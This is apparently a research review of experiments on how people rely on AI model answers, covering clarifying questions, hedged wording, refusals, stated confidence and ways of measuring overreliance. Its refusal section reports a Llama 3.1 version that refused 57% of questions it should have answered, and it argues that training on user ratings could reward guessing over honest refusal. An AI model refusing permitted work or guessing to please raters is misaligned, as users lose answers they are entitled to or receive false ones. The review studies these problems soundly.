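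*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested a shallower kind of personalisation. 407 people decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional city's flood barriers. An assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. For some participants, it explained the same arguments with analogies from their job, studies or hobbies. In every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget changed their minds, and the tailoring made no detectable difference. But an analogy from someone's job, unlike a plan to fit the lock themselves, doesn't give them anything they asked for.

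*Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (2026) is closer to the lock task. Yang, Kagawa and Baba studied explanations that appeal to the criteria a person uses to decide, and they warn that plausible but inaccurate explanations of this kind can steer people. Yazan and colleagues report that these explanations increased agreement with the AI's advice in two of three tasks. Fit may therefore matter more when it concerns what the user wants from the decision than when it only changes how the argument is presented.

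### The case for asking

Assistants still have reason to ask clarifying questions. Participants in the lock experiment rated the questions at about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and few found them much effort. However, the researchers had picked the best of three candidate questions for each part, and worse ones might only annoy people.

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that people also like questions about their own concerns. In interviews, ten people tried two versions of a health chatbot, and eight preferred the one that asked questions for at least four turns before it answered. One said the questions made him feel "a little more confident that it wants to know more".

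In a later experiment, 130 people discussed a health question of their own with both an ordinary chatbot and one that the researchers had trained to seek details. The trained chatbot asked a clarifying question in its first reply in 88% of conversations, compared with 8% for the ordinary one. People rated the trained one as more helpful and better tailored to their situation. In a direct comparison, though, they did not significantly prefer either chatbot for future use.

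The trained chatbot also showed its best answer so far in a separate column, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of asking before answering. Sayres and colleagues didn't measure whether people noticed errors, either. If questions make people more confident in a chatbot, as they did for the man in the interviews, people could rate it highly while checking its answers less.

Their research suggests one reason to ask before answering. When another version gave an answer and asked for details in the same reply, only one of ten people responded directly to its questions. Some didn't notice the questions or thought they were rhetorical.

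Asking also has an advantage that the lock experiment rules out by design. Zheng and colleagues planted the same number of faults in both groups, whereas a real assistant that asks should make fewer mistakes. Let f be the share of answers that are faulty when the assistant doesn't ask, and g the share when it does. If people respond as they did in the experiment, they accept a faulty answer in 0.39f of all cases without questions and in 0.52g with them. Asking therefore reduces the number of faulty answers people accept when

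0.52g < 0.39f, or g < 0.75f.

Asking has to prevent at least a quarter of the faults, for example by reducing the share of faulty answers from 20% to 15%. A question about the budget could easily do this if most bad flat recommendations come from not knowing the budget. A question about whether the user prefers a modern kitchen probably wouldn't, because it would make the answer more pleasing but wouldn't prevent a missed moving date.

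### Keeping users alert after a question

Zheng and colleagues make three proposals for keeping the benefits of questions without the loss of scrutiny. They haven't tested any of them.

One option is for the assistant, after asking its questions, to mark which parts of a plan follow the user's choices, which requirements it has checked and which conclusions rest on assumptions. In the lock task, it might say that it chose self-installation because the user asked for it, but hasn't confirmed the delivery date. The researchers warn that marking installation as "covered" could make people even less likely to check it. Marking the deadline as checked would carry the same risk if the check was wrong. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a sentence expressing certainty made people more confident whether or not the reasoning was sound.

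The system could also do more of the checking itself, with no extra work for the user. It can re-examine the parts it asked about before it shows the answer. Checking for broken requirements is promising because the request states each requirement explicitly. However, a model that overlooked the deadline once could overlook it again, so checking each requirement separately would probably work better than a general instruction to be careful.

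The third is cognitive forcing after the answer. The assistant could ask the user to compare the proposed schedule with their deadline before they accept it. Srinivasan and Thomason's results give this some support, since pausing and asking users to consider the AI's answer reduced overreliance when trust was high. Zheng and colleagues recommend saving such prompts for points where a mistake would matter, because each one takes effort. The wording also matters, because "Does this plan suit you?" invites a quick yes from someone who has just got what they asked for, while "Will the bracket arrive before you leave?" prompts them to check the delivery date.

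## Answers that are qualified or refused

An assistant can't always get missing information by asking, because the user may not have it either. When the user doesn't, the assistant can give a qualified answer or decline to answer.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But...* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of stated doubt. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer unaided. They could use any resources, and for each question most also saw an answer with links, attributed to a fictional AI system. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and chose four that were right and four that were wrong.

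One group saw no AI answers, and another saw answers without hedges. In the other two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
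| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Desire to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy, while impersonal hedges had no significant effect on either. But the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly on these measures, so the evidence that using "I" matters is weak. Using "I" did, however, make people less keen to use the system.

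A random hedge could improve accuracy because the AI was right only half the time and people did better without it. Anything that sent them back to their own research was therefore likely to help. When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, and an impersonal one raised it from 32.8% to 48.0%. When the AI was right, the first-person hedge lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%, and the impersonal one lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1%.

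The break-even rule for cognitive forcing applies here too. If people responded in the same way to an AI that was right 75% of the time, a first-person hedge would change their accuracy by

0.25 × 8.4 − 0.75 × 3.0 = −0.15 percentage points,

and an impersonal one by

0.25 × 15.2 − 0.75 × 11.7 = −5.0 points.

Random hedging would then be useless or harmful.

Much of the improvement also came from questions that the system answered without a hedge. People in the first-person group got 73.6% of those questions right, compared with 63.9% in the group that saw only plain answers. These estimates come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the hedges made people warier of the whole system, not just the hedged answers.

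### What people read into the wording

An assistant's doubts would be more useful if they reflected its chance of being right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how much information about that chance reaches users, who normally see only the text. The researchers measured a language model's confidence by the probabilities it assigns to the answers it could give.

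The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. The confidence of the three models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) scored between 0.75 and 0.78. When 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right, they scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, they also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

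Another 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and stated certainty. They were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that expressed certainty. Longer explanations raised their confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong. On that task, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of certainty.

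*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that wording had even larger effects. People relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". In the medical experiment, by contrast, people agreed with more than 70% of the hedged answers. One likely reason is that those answers also gave a fluent explanation with sources, which may have undone much of the hedge's effect.

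Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two already matched, such as ratings of "I am not sure" answers that the model had given a low probability. In this subset, people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their calibration error, the average gap between people's confidence and the models' accuracy, was also lower. This average is across bands of ratings and gives more weight to bands with more ratings.

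However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user has a more reliable source to consult. Someone choosing a flat can check their bank statement, but these participants had only their own limited knowledge.

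The simulation may also understate the benefit of matching, because nobody in it used an assistant whose wording was consistently informative. People might learn to pay more attention to such an assistant's doubts.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

An AI can do harm by stating either more or less confidence than its accuracy warrants. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 126 people each. Participants guessed whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's guess with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

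In the first experiment, participants had no help in judging the AI. In the second, the researchers told them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback during ten practice tasks. The table shows how much participants' accuracy improved between their first and final choices in the 30 tasks that followed.

| AI's average stated confidence | Improvement without help | Improvement with help |
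| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

People accepted more wrong advice when its stated confidence was too high and rejected more correct advice when it was too low. Understating confidence by ten points reduced accuracy about as much as overstating it by ten. An assistant that hedges every answer may therefore do as much harm as one that hedges too little.

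Without help, only 29% of participants noticed the underconfident AI's bias, and 26% noticed the overconfident AI's. With help, about three-quarters did, but their final choices improved no more than without it. People who knew that the AI was overconfident accepted less wrong advice, but they also rejected more right advice. They seem to have trusted the AI less in general, including its guesses, even though those were no less accurate. In principle, they could have subtracted ten points from each confidence score instead.

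Which answers an assistant hedges affects how many errors a user can find. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and hedges 20 of them, and a user checks only those 20. If the assistant hedges at random, the user will be checking about 4 of the 20 errors. If only 40% of the hedged answers are right, the user will be checking 12 of the errors, and so can find three times as many with the same amount of checking. The unhedged answers are also safer to accept, because 90% of them are right.

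### Does stated doubt lead to checking?

The most direct evidence that people check an answer more often when it expresses doubt comes from a very small pilot in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025). Six participants saw quiz questions with answers from a chatbot. Half of the answers began with "I'm not sure", and half had a source unrelated to the question. Participants opened the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the others. After opening it, they accepted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% with an unrelated one.

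With six people, the result is only suggestive. The figures are also odd, because they imply that when people didn't open the source, they accepted almost every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a matching one. They should have had little way of telling the two apart.

In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, the group that saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34% of the questions with a hedged answer and 23% of the others, a significant difference. But use of sources did not differ significantly between the groups that saw hedges and the group that saw only plain answers.

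The pattern is also weak in ordinary use. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of chatbot replies and user responses. Several features of replies, including uncertainty, tended to precede both checking and challenges to the answer. Only uncertainty favoured checking over challenging overall, and the association was small. It may not be causal, since users may be inclined to check answers to the questions that make a model unsure anyway.

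More detailed displays of uncertainty can reduce checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. Each of the others saw one of three displays:

- **A single score for the whole answer.** This lowered people's confidence in their own final answers without changing how often they agreed with the AI.
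- **A diagram with a score for each step of the argument.** This also lowered their confidence, and they searched the web and opened links less often.
- **Shading on individual words.** This made people agree with the AI more often.

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues think the diagram led people to rely on the uncertainty scores instead of checking facts elsewhere. That would be a poor substitute, because models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. The displays differed in both appearance and detail, and the scores came from different methods, so the experiment can't show that the level of detail caused the differences in results.

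### Removing the doubtful parts

If flagging doubtful content doesn't reliably help, an assistant could leave it out. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested this with 148 IBM employees, who played journalists and read AI-written biographies of little-known people. On average, 43% of the facts in each biography were wrong. Each participant saw one of five versions. One version replaced false details with vaguer statements, so "moving to Paris in 1950" could become "moving to another country in the 1950s".

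After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

| Version | Trust in the AI (1–5) | Judged the statement correctly | Opened the source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmarked | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Doubtful parts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
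| Doubtful parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Participants trusted the AI significantly more when it removed or blurred the doubtful parts than with the other three versions. This extra trust was justified, because those biographies contained no known errors. Participants were also significantly better at judging statements with these two versions than when the doubtful parts were highlighted, though not significantly better than with the unmarked version. Differences between versions in how often they opened the source could be due to chance.

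The poor result for highlighting is surprising because the highlights marked exactly the parts that were wrong. Anyone who understood and trusted them could have judged almost every statement correctly. Some people may have mistaken the colour for emphasis, or thought the highlights made checking unnecessary.

Removing content looks better here than it would in practice, because human fact-checkers had labelled every error. Software would remove some true statements and miss some errors, which readers might then assume had passed a check. The task may also have favoured removal, since participants could reject a statement simply because the biography no longer mentioned it.

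Removing doubtful details works best when a long answer contains a few of them. It is less useful when one missing fact affects the whole answer, as in "Take Mill Road", where removing the doubtful part would leave nothing.

### Warnings about the assistant as a whole

Many chatbots carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a warning with fuller explanations of the risks of using language models for health information. Some of the 500 participants read about general risks and others about risks specific to health. Some also read how the models work and why this leads to errors.

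The fuller explanations lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, and the health-specific versions lowered it further. They did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a model. People who knew more about AI did feel more confident after reading them, while people with a low need for cognition felt less confident.

In Lee and See's terms, this kind of warning lacks specificity. It may reduce excessive trust in the assistant as a whole, but it can't help someone decide whether a particular recommendation is doubtful. The warning shifted people towards web searches for medical questions but not for emotional companionship, so they seem to have applied it to some uses more than others. Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether people then relied on good answers and rejected bad ones. People may also feel confident that they know when to rely on a model and be wrong.

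### Answers that state their conditions

None of these experiments tested an answer that states its conditions, such as "Mill Road if you can afford £1,400 a month, Park Street if not", so their results may not apply to such answers. "I'm not sure" leaves the user to guess the reason. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI had expressed uncertainty, most thought it had been unable to answer the question, but a few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human.

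A conditional answer shows the user what to check. To give one, the assistant doesn't have to estimate its own accuracy, only recognise that the budget matters and is unknown. But models often fail to detect missing information, and a conditional answer that omits an important condition could mislead. Stating one condition might also make people less likely to catch other problems, as clarifying questions did in the smart-lock experiment.

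Researchers could give people the same recommendation to rent a flat in plain, hedged and conditional forms, along with background information showing that the flat is too expensive for half of them. They could then record how many people notice this before accepting, and whether they also notice a second problem that the conditional answer doesn't mention.

### Refusing to answer

When an assistant refuses to answer, it doesn't give the user a wrong answer to settle on. In the film experiments, people were far more willing to say "I don't know" when they had no AI answer. But users may dislike refusals enough to prefer an assistant that guesses.

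Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied AI refusals with 599 people in the United States. Each person read 18 questions on topics such as health, law and finance, with prepared replies from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People in one group saw no refusals, those in two other groups saw two each, and those in the last two groups saw four each. Half of the remaining replies were true and half were false.

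The basic refusal was "I'm unable to answer that question." At each frequency, one group also got an explanation, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply and the accuracy of every answer from 1 to 5.

In every group that saw refusals, people were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. The reported averages imply satisfaction ratings of about 3.75 for true answers and 3.0 for false ones. The ratings for refusals were much lower:

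| | Without explanation | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two refusals | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals | 1.24 | 1.41 (not significantly higher) |

On average, people rated false answers about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.9 for true ones. Many probably thought the false answers were at least partly right, so they may not have knowingly preferred falsehoods. It is reasonable to be more satisfied with an answer that might be right than with none.

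An explanation helped only when refusals were rare. Even then, average satisfaction over all 18 replies was slightly lower than in the group without refusals (3.21 against 3.38). But refusals did not significantly change people's overall evaluation of the system, which combined 13 ratings, including whether it seemed competent and trustworthy.

People with a greater need for closure, meaning a stronger desire for definite answers, were no more dissatisfied with individual refusals than others were. But they rated the system that never refused more highly than the systems that did, and they distinguished less between true and false answers when rating accuracy. They may therefore be more vulnerable to false answers.

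### Why refusing earned no credit

Nahar and colleagues found no evidence that an assistant's answers seem more reliable when it sometimes admits it can't answer. People rated true answers about equally accurate whether the system never refused, refused twice or refused four times, and the same held for false answers.

Participants in this experiment were right not to give the systems credit for refusing. Half of the answers were false in every group, so the systems that refused some questions were no more accurate on the ones they answered. A real assistant should refuse mainly when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it would get 80 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, and it refuses 10 of which it would have got only 3 right. It then gets 77 of the remaining 90 right, or about 86%, so those answers deserve more trust.

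The results suggest that people won't assume this without evidence. They can't show whether people would learn it from experience, because participants received no feedback and the refusals were unrelated to the quality of the other answers.

Refusals are also unhelpful when the assistant could have answered correctly. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of made-up answers but refused 57% of the questions it should have answered. When the missing information is the user's budget, a refusal is less useful than a clarifying question or a conditional answer. The experiment did not include these alternatives.

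### What user ratings would reward

Nahar and colleagues warn that training chatbots on user ratings could reward guessing. Their satisfaction ratings show how strong the incentive might be. Suppose training maximises these ratings, and a model has probability p of being right if it answers. Guessing then earns an average of

3.75p + 3.0(1 − p) = 3.0 + 0.75p.

The highest average rating for a refusal was 1.91. Guessing therefore gets a higher average rating even when p is 0, so a model trained only on these ratings would do best by never refusing.

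Fact-checking would help, but might not be enough. If raters checked every answer and gave false ones the lowest mark, 1, guessing would earn 1 + 2.75p. This is still more than 1.91 whenever p is above about 0.33, so the model would sometimes guess when it was probably wrong. To prevent this, developers would have to score good refusals higher than users do, or penalise false answers more heavily than a five-point scale allows.

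These figures only illustrate the problem. Participants rated answers to questions they hadn't asked and had nothing to lose if an answer was false. Many developers also train models on accuracy checks, which would change the incentive.

Ratings of whole conversations might penalise refusals less, since people's overall evaluation of the system did not fall significantly when it refused. But it did not rise either, so such ratings would still do little to encourage refusals. The timing of ratings may matter more. A user may rate "Take Mill Road" highly at first, but is likely to rate it much lower after comparing the rent with their bank balance.

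## Comparing the studies: measures and designs

The table compares the main experiments described so far, which changed different things and measured different outcomes. The first column gives a short name for the section that describes each study. "First judgment" means that participants recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's.

| Section: study | What changed | AI wrong | First judgment | Main measures | Effect |
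| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate answers: Marcoccia and colleagues | AI available or not | Almost always | No | "I don't know" answers, accuracy, confidence | Far fewer "I don't know" answers, lower accuracy |
| Immediate answers: Shaw and Nave | AI available or not | About half | No | Accuracy, agreement, confidence | Right advice raised accuracy, wrong advice lowered it |
| Immediate answers: Jones and colleagues | Feedback on the AI's record | 0%, 50% or 100% at first | Yes | Persuasion | Without feedback, a bad record did not reduce reliance |
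| Wait, ask or decide first: Buçinca and colleagues | 30-second wait, advice on request, or own decision first | 25% | In one version | Accuracy, overreliance | Less overreliance, similar overall accuracy |
| Wait, ask or decide first: Kokje and colleagues | Advice on request, or only on disagreement | 7.5% | In one experiment | Accuracy | No significant overall change |
| Wait, ask or decide first: Srinivasan and Thomason | 10-second pause before or after the answer | 29% | Yes | Trust, reliance, accuracy | Only the pause after the answer, at high trust, helped |
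| Clinicians: Everett and colleagues | AI before or after own diagnosis | Lost 13% of marks | In one group | Diagnostic score | No significant difference |
| Writing: Zhi and colleagues | Early, late, constant or no chatbot | Not controlled | No | Essay score, recall | Early access beat late access in 10 minutes; probably the reverse in 30 |
| Writing: Su and colleagues | Text-writing mode locked at first | 50% of test passages | In one group | Time, copying, error-spotting | More time, less copying, no better error-spotting |
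| Response time: Tan and colleagues | Wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds | Not scored | No | Ratings, prompts | Answers seemed more thoughtful after longer waits; trust unchanged |
| Clarifying questions: Zheng and colleagues | Two questions before the answer | 67% | No | Acceptance, reading time, sources opened | Less reading, more acceptance of right and wrong answers |
| Qualified or refused: Kim and colleagues | "I'm not sure" on half the answers | 50% | No | Agreement, accuracy | Less agreement, higher accuracy |
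| Qualified or refused: Nahar and colleagues | Two or four refusals in 18 replies | 50% of answers | No | Satisfaction, perceived accuracy | Refusals unpopular, other answers seemed no more accurate |

Counting the designs that helped would mean little because the AI's error rate varied so widely, from 7.5% of the face pairs to almost all of the film questions. The studies also measure "overreliance" in different ways, and the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion.

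### Switching after disagreement

If people record a first answer, researchers can see what they do when the AI contradicts it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on diagnosing diseases from symptoms, used two measures that Schemmer and colleagues had proposed:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the user was wrong and the AI right

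relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the user was right and the AI wrong

An ideal user scores 1 on both. Suppose someone answers 100 two-option questions, and the AI is right on 80 of them.

| | Agreed with the AI from the start | Disagreed, then switched | Disagreed, kept own answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right (80) | 60 | 12 | 8 |
| AI wrong (20) | 10 | 3 | 7 |

This user's relative AI reliance is 12/20 = 0.60, and their relative self-reliance is 7/10 = 0.70. Both measures ignore the 70 questions on which the user and the AI agreed from the start. Von Felten and colleagues explain that in those cases nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or simply thought the same.

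Other researchers count every question. By that method, the user ended up with the AI's wrong answer on 13 of 20 questions, which is 65% overreliance, and rejected its right answer on 8 of 80, which is 10% underreliance. Counting only disagreements gives 30% overreliance and 40% underreliance. The same behaviour therefore looks like accepting too much advice under the first method and too little under the second.

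Counting every case shows how often people end up wrong when the AI is wrong, while counting only disagreements shows how they respond when the AI contradicts them. Researchers haven't settled on either method. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten counted every case, ten counted only disagreements, and two gave a separate label to each combination of first answer, advice and final answer.

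### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far someone moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a user first guesses that a flat's monthly bills will be £40 but settles on £55 after the assistant says £60, the weight of advice is (55 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice.

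Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave advice little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people made forecasts about city services and kept only about a third of the weight on their own first estimate after seeing recommendations from two AI sources. But two advisers should together count for more than one, so this difference doesn't show that people defer more to AI.

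A high weight on advice isn't necessarily too high, because the best weight depends on the true answer. It is 0.5 if the bills turn out to be £50 and 1 if they turn out to be £60. Averages can also mislead, because a group in which half ignore the advice and half copy it has the same average weight as a group in which everyone moves halfway.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory measures discrimination and the acceptance threshold separately. It assumes that each answer strikes the user as more or less convincing, and that the user accepts any answer that passes their threshold. Right answers are more convincing on average, but some wrong answers are more convincing than some right ones.

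Let H be the share of right answers that people accept and F the share of wrong ones. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discrimination, d′, and the acceptance threshold, c, are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

A d′ of 0 means people accept right and wrong answers equally often. A negative c means they lean towards accepting answers, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting them. Berger and colleagues used this model to explain how people respond to AI advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for scoring how well job candidates check an AI's work.

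The table applies the formulas to two earlier results. In the second, when a person disagreed with the AI, either that person then saw the AI's advice or a tie-breaker who hadn't seen it decided.

| | Sided with right answers | Sided with wrong answers | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No clarifying questions | 61% | 39% | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Two clarifying questions | 76% | 52% | 0.66 | −0.38 |
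| Person saw the advice | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Tie-breaker | 71% | 53% | 0.48 | −0.31 |

Clarifying questions mainly lowered the threshold, with no clear change in discrimination. If every decision is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.4 to 0.6 for the change in d′ and −0.6 to −0.15 for the change in c. The second comparison also shows a difference mainly in the threshold.

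These rates are only illustrations because they are pooled from many people, and pooling can understate skill. Suppose two users both have a d′ of 2, but their thresholds are −1 and 1. The first accepts 98% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and the second accepts 50% and 2%. Their combined rates are about 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.28.

Calculating d′ for each person wouldn't solve the problem in the clarifying-question study, because each participant saw only one correct answer and two faulty ones. Someone who accepted neither faulty answer would have an F of 0, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers, making F (0 + 0.5)/(2 + 1) = 0.17, but with so few answers the correction largely determines the result. A statistical model that estimates everyone's thresholds together would be better.

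Pooling also hides a difference between fault locations. With the same 76% acceptance rate for correct answers, d′ is about 0.45 for faults in parts the assistant had asked about and 0.88 for faults elsewhere. Some of the fall in c also reflects the better fit of the answers. Zheng and colleagues avoid calling acceptance overreliance for a similar reason.

### Confidence and the calibration gap

The simplest measure of calibration is

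calibration gap = average confidence − percentage of answers that are right.

Study 2 of the film experiments provides an example.

| | Confidence | Right | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI, no money at stake | 29.6 | 27.6% | +2 |
| AI, no money at stake | 75.9 | 10.0% | +66 |
| No AI, money at stake | 37.7 | 33.4% | +4 |
| AI, money at stake | 73.5 | 17.3% | +56 |

The gap depends on how the researchers scored "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues don't say how they scored it, but they almost certainly counted it as not correct. If they had left out declined questions, anyone who declined all six would have no accuracy score. Some participants in Studies 2 and 3 very probably declined all six, yet only one of the 1,655 participants has no score.

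Leaving out declined questions would hardly change the result. Without AI or money, people correctly answered about 33% of the questions they attempted. Their average confidence in those answers was probably between 30 and 36, so the gap between confidence and accuracy would be between about −4 and +2. With AI, people declined so rarely that the gap would stay at about 66.

A gap of zero doesn't guarantee good calibration, because errors can cancel out. Suppose someone is 90% confident in ten answers, of which seven are right, and 30% confident in another ten, of which five are right. Their average confidence and their accuracy are both 60%. The calibration error avoids this by taking the size of the gap within each band of confidence:

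calibration error = ½ × |90 − 70| + ½ × |30 − 50| = 20 points.

The film study measured participants' confidence in their own answers, which isn't the same as trust in the AI. To measure trust calibration directly, researchers can ask people how likely the AI is to be right and subtract its actual accuracy from their estimate, as Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju's data allow. Someone who expects 80 right answers in 100 from an assistant that gets 65 right has a trust gap of +15 points.

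### What trust scales can show

Most trust questionnaires can't measure calibration, because a rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. They can show that one group trusts an assistant more than another, but not which group is closer to the right level. Peh and colleagues describe the general principle that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself, so a trust scale may be valid for comparing groups but not as evidence of good calibration.

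High trust scores also do not show that people rely on a system appropriately. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. A general trust scale may also fail to measure trust in a particular answer, as seems to have happened in the smart-lock experiment.

Short scales have the further problem of random error. If one item has reliability ρ, meaning the share of variation in its scores that isn't noise, then k similar items together have reliability

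kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

If a single item has a reliability of 0.50, a scale of three such items has a reliability of 0.75, and a scale of six has 0.86. Noise makes relationships look weaker than they are. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, so measuring each variable with one item of reliability 0.50 would halve the correlation. Adding items reduces the noise, but it doesn't help if the items measure the wrong thing.

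### What logs of checking can show

Software can record which sources people open. Two useful measures are

checking rate = answers with at least one source opened / all answers

checking depth = source openings / answers with at least one source opened.

In the smart-lock experiment, people opened sources an average of 1.6 times per answer without questions and 1.1 times with them, but the difference was not significant. Dividing these averages by the checking rates of 46% and 37% gives a depth of about 3.5 and 3.0 openings per checked answer.

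However, a log has to record the kind of check that would reveal the error. The faulty paragraphs in that experiment reported their sources accurately, so a participant could open every source and find nothing wrong. Another participant could spot the missed deadline by glancing at the list of requirements, which the log would not record. Reading time covers both kinds of checking but also includes slow reading and distraction.

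It also matters whether people check the right answers. A simple measure is

targeting = checking rate on wrong answers − checking rate on right answers.

Someone who opens sources for 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones has a targeting score of 30 points. Among people who had answered clarifying questions, Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference in reading time or source use between correct and faulty answers, and so no clear sign of targeting.

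Participants who later said they had only suspected a problem kept the faulty paragraph almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (90% vs. 92% of the time). Those who had noticed the fault kept it 24% of the time.

### Checking in real conversations

Records of ordinary chatbot use avoid the artificial setting. Biswas and Lin analysed conversations containing 368,644 user replies to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of those replies, users asked for support (for example, "What is your source?") or disputed the answer.

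This measure differs from the share of answers that people verify. It leaves out answers to which nobody replied, such as when a user reads "Take Mill Road", closes the window and calls the landlord. It also counts someone as accepting the answer if they check the rent in another tab and then carry on chatting. A language model labelled the data. One person reviewed 200 examples it had labelled as checking and 200 it had labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of them respectively. Nobody measured how many cases the model missed.

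Users also had few sources to check. Almost a third of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Some sources may have been lost when the conversations were saved.

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 71% of answers or more. Users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but within a single conversation this difference shrank to between −3 and +8 points, depending on the method. Most of the difference therefore comes from variation between conversations, perhaps because some users are more sceptical or because users question answers more on some topics. An experiment with few participants could easily end up with more sceptics in one group than in another.

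### Behavioural signs of overreliance

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of overreliance in mouse and keyboard activity. Seventy-seven people used a chatbot on their own computers to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies, and they measured overreliance by how much those errors affected people's final work.

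People who relied less on the chatbot's errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and move around the page in small, precise steps, and they often edited text after pasting it. Those who relied more on the errors tended to skip the initial reading, copy whole sections and keep returning to the chatbot's replies. Some hesitated over a false claim, asked the chatbot about it and accepted it anyway.

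That last pattern can make records of real conversations misleading, because "Are you sure?" counts as checking even if the user then accepts a wrong answer from the same chatbot.

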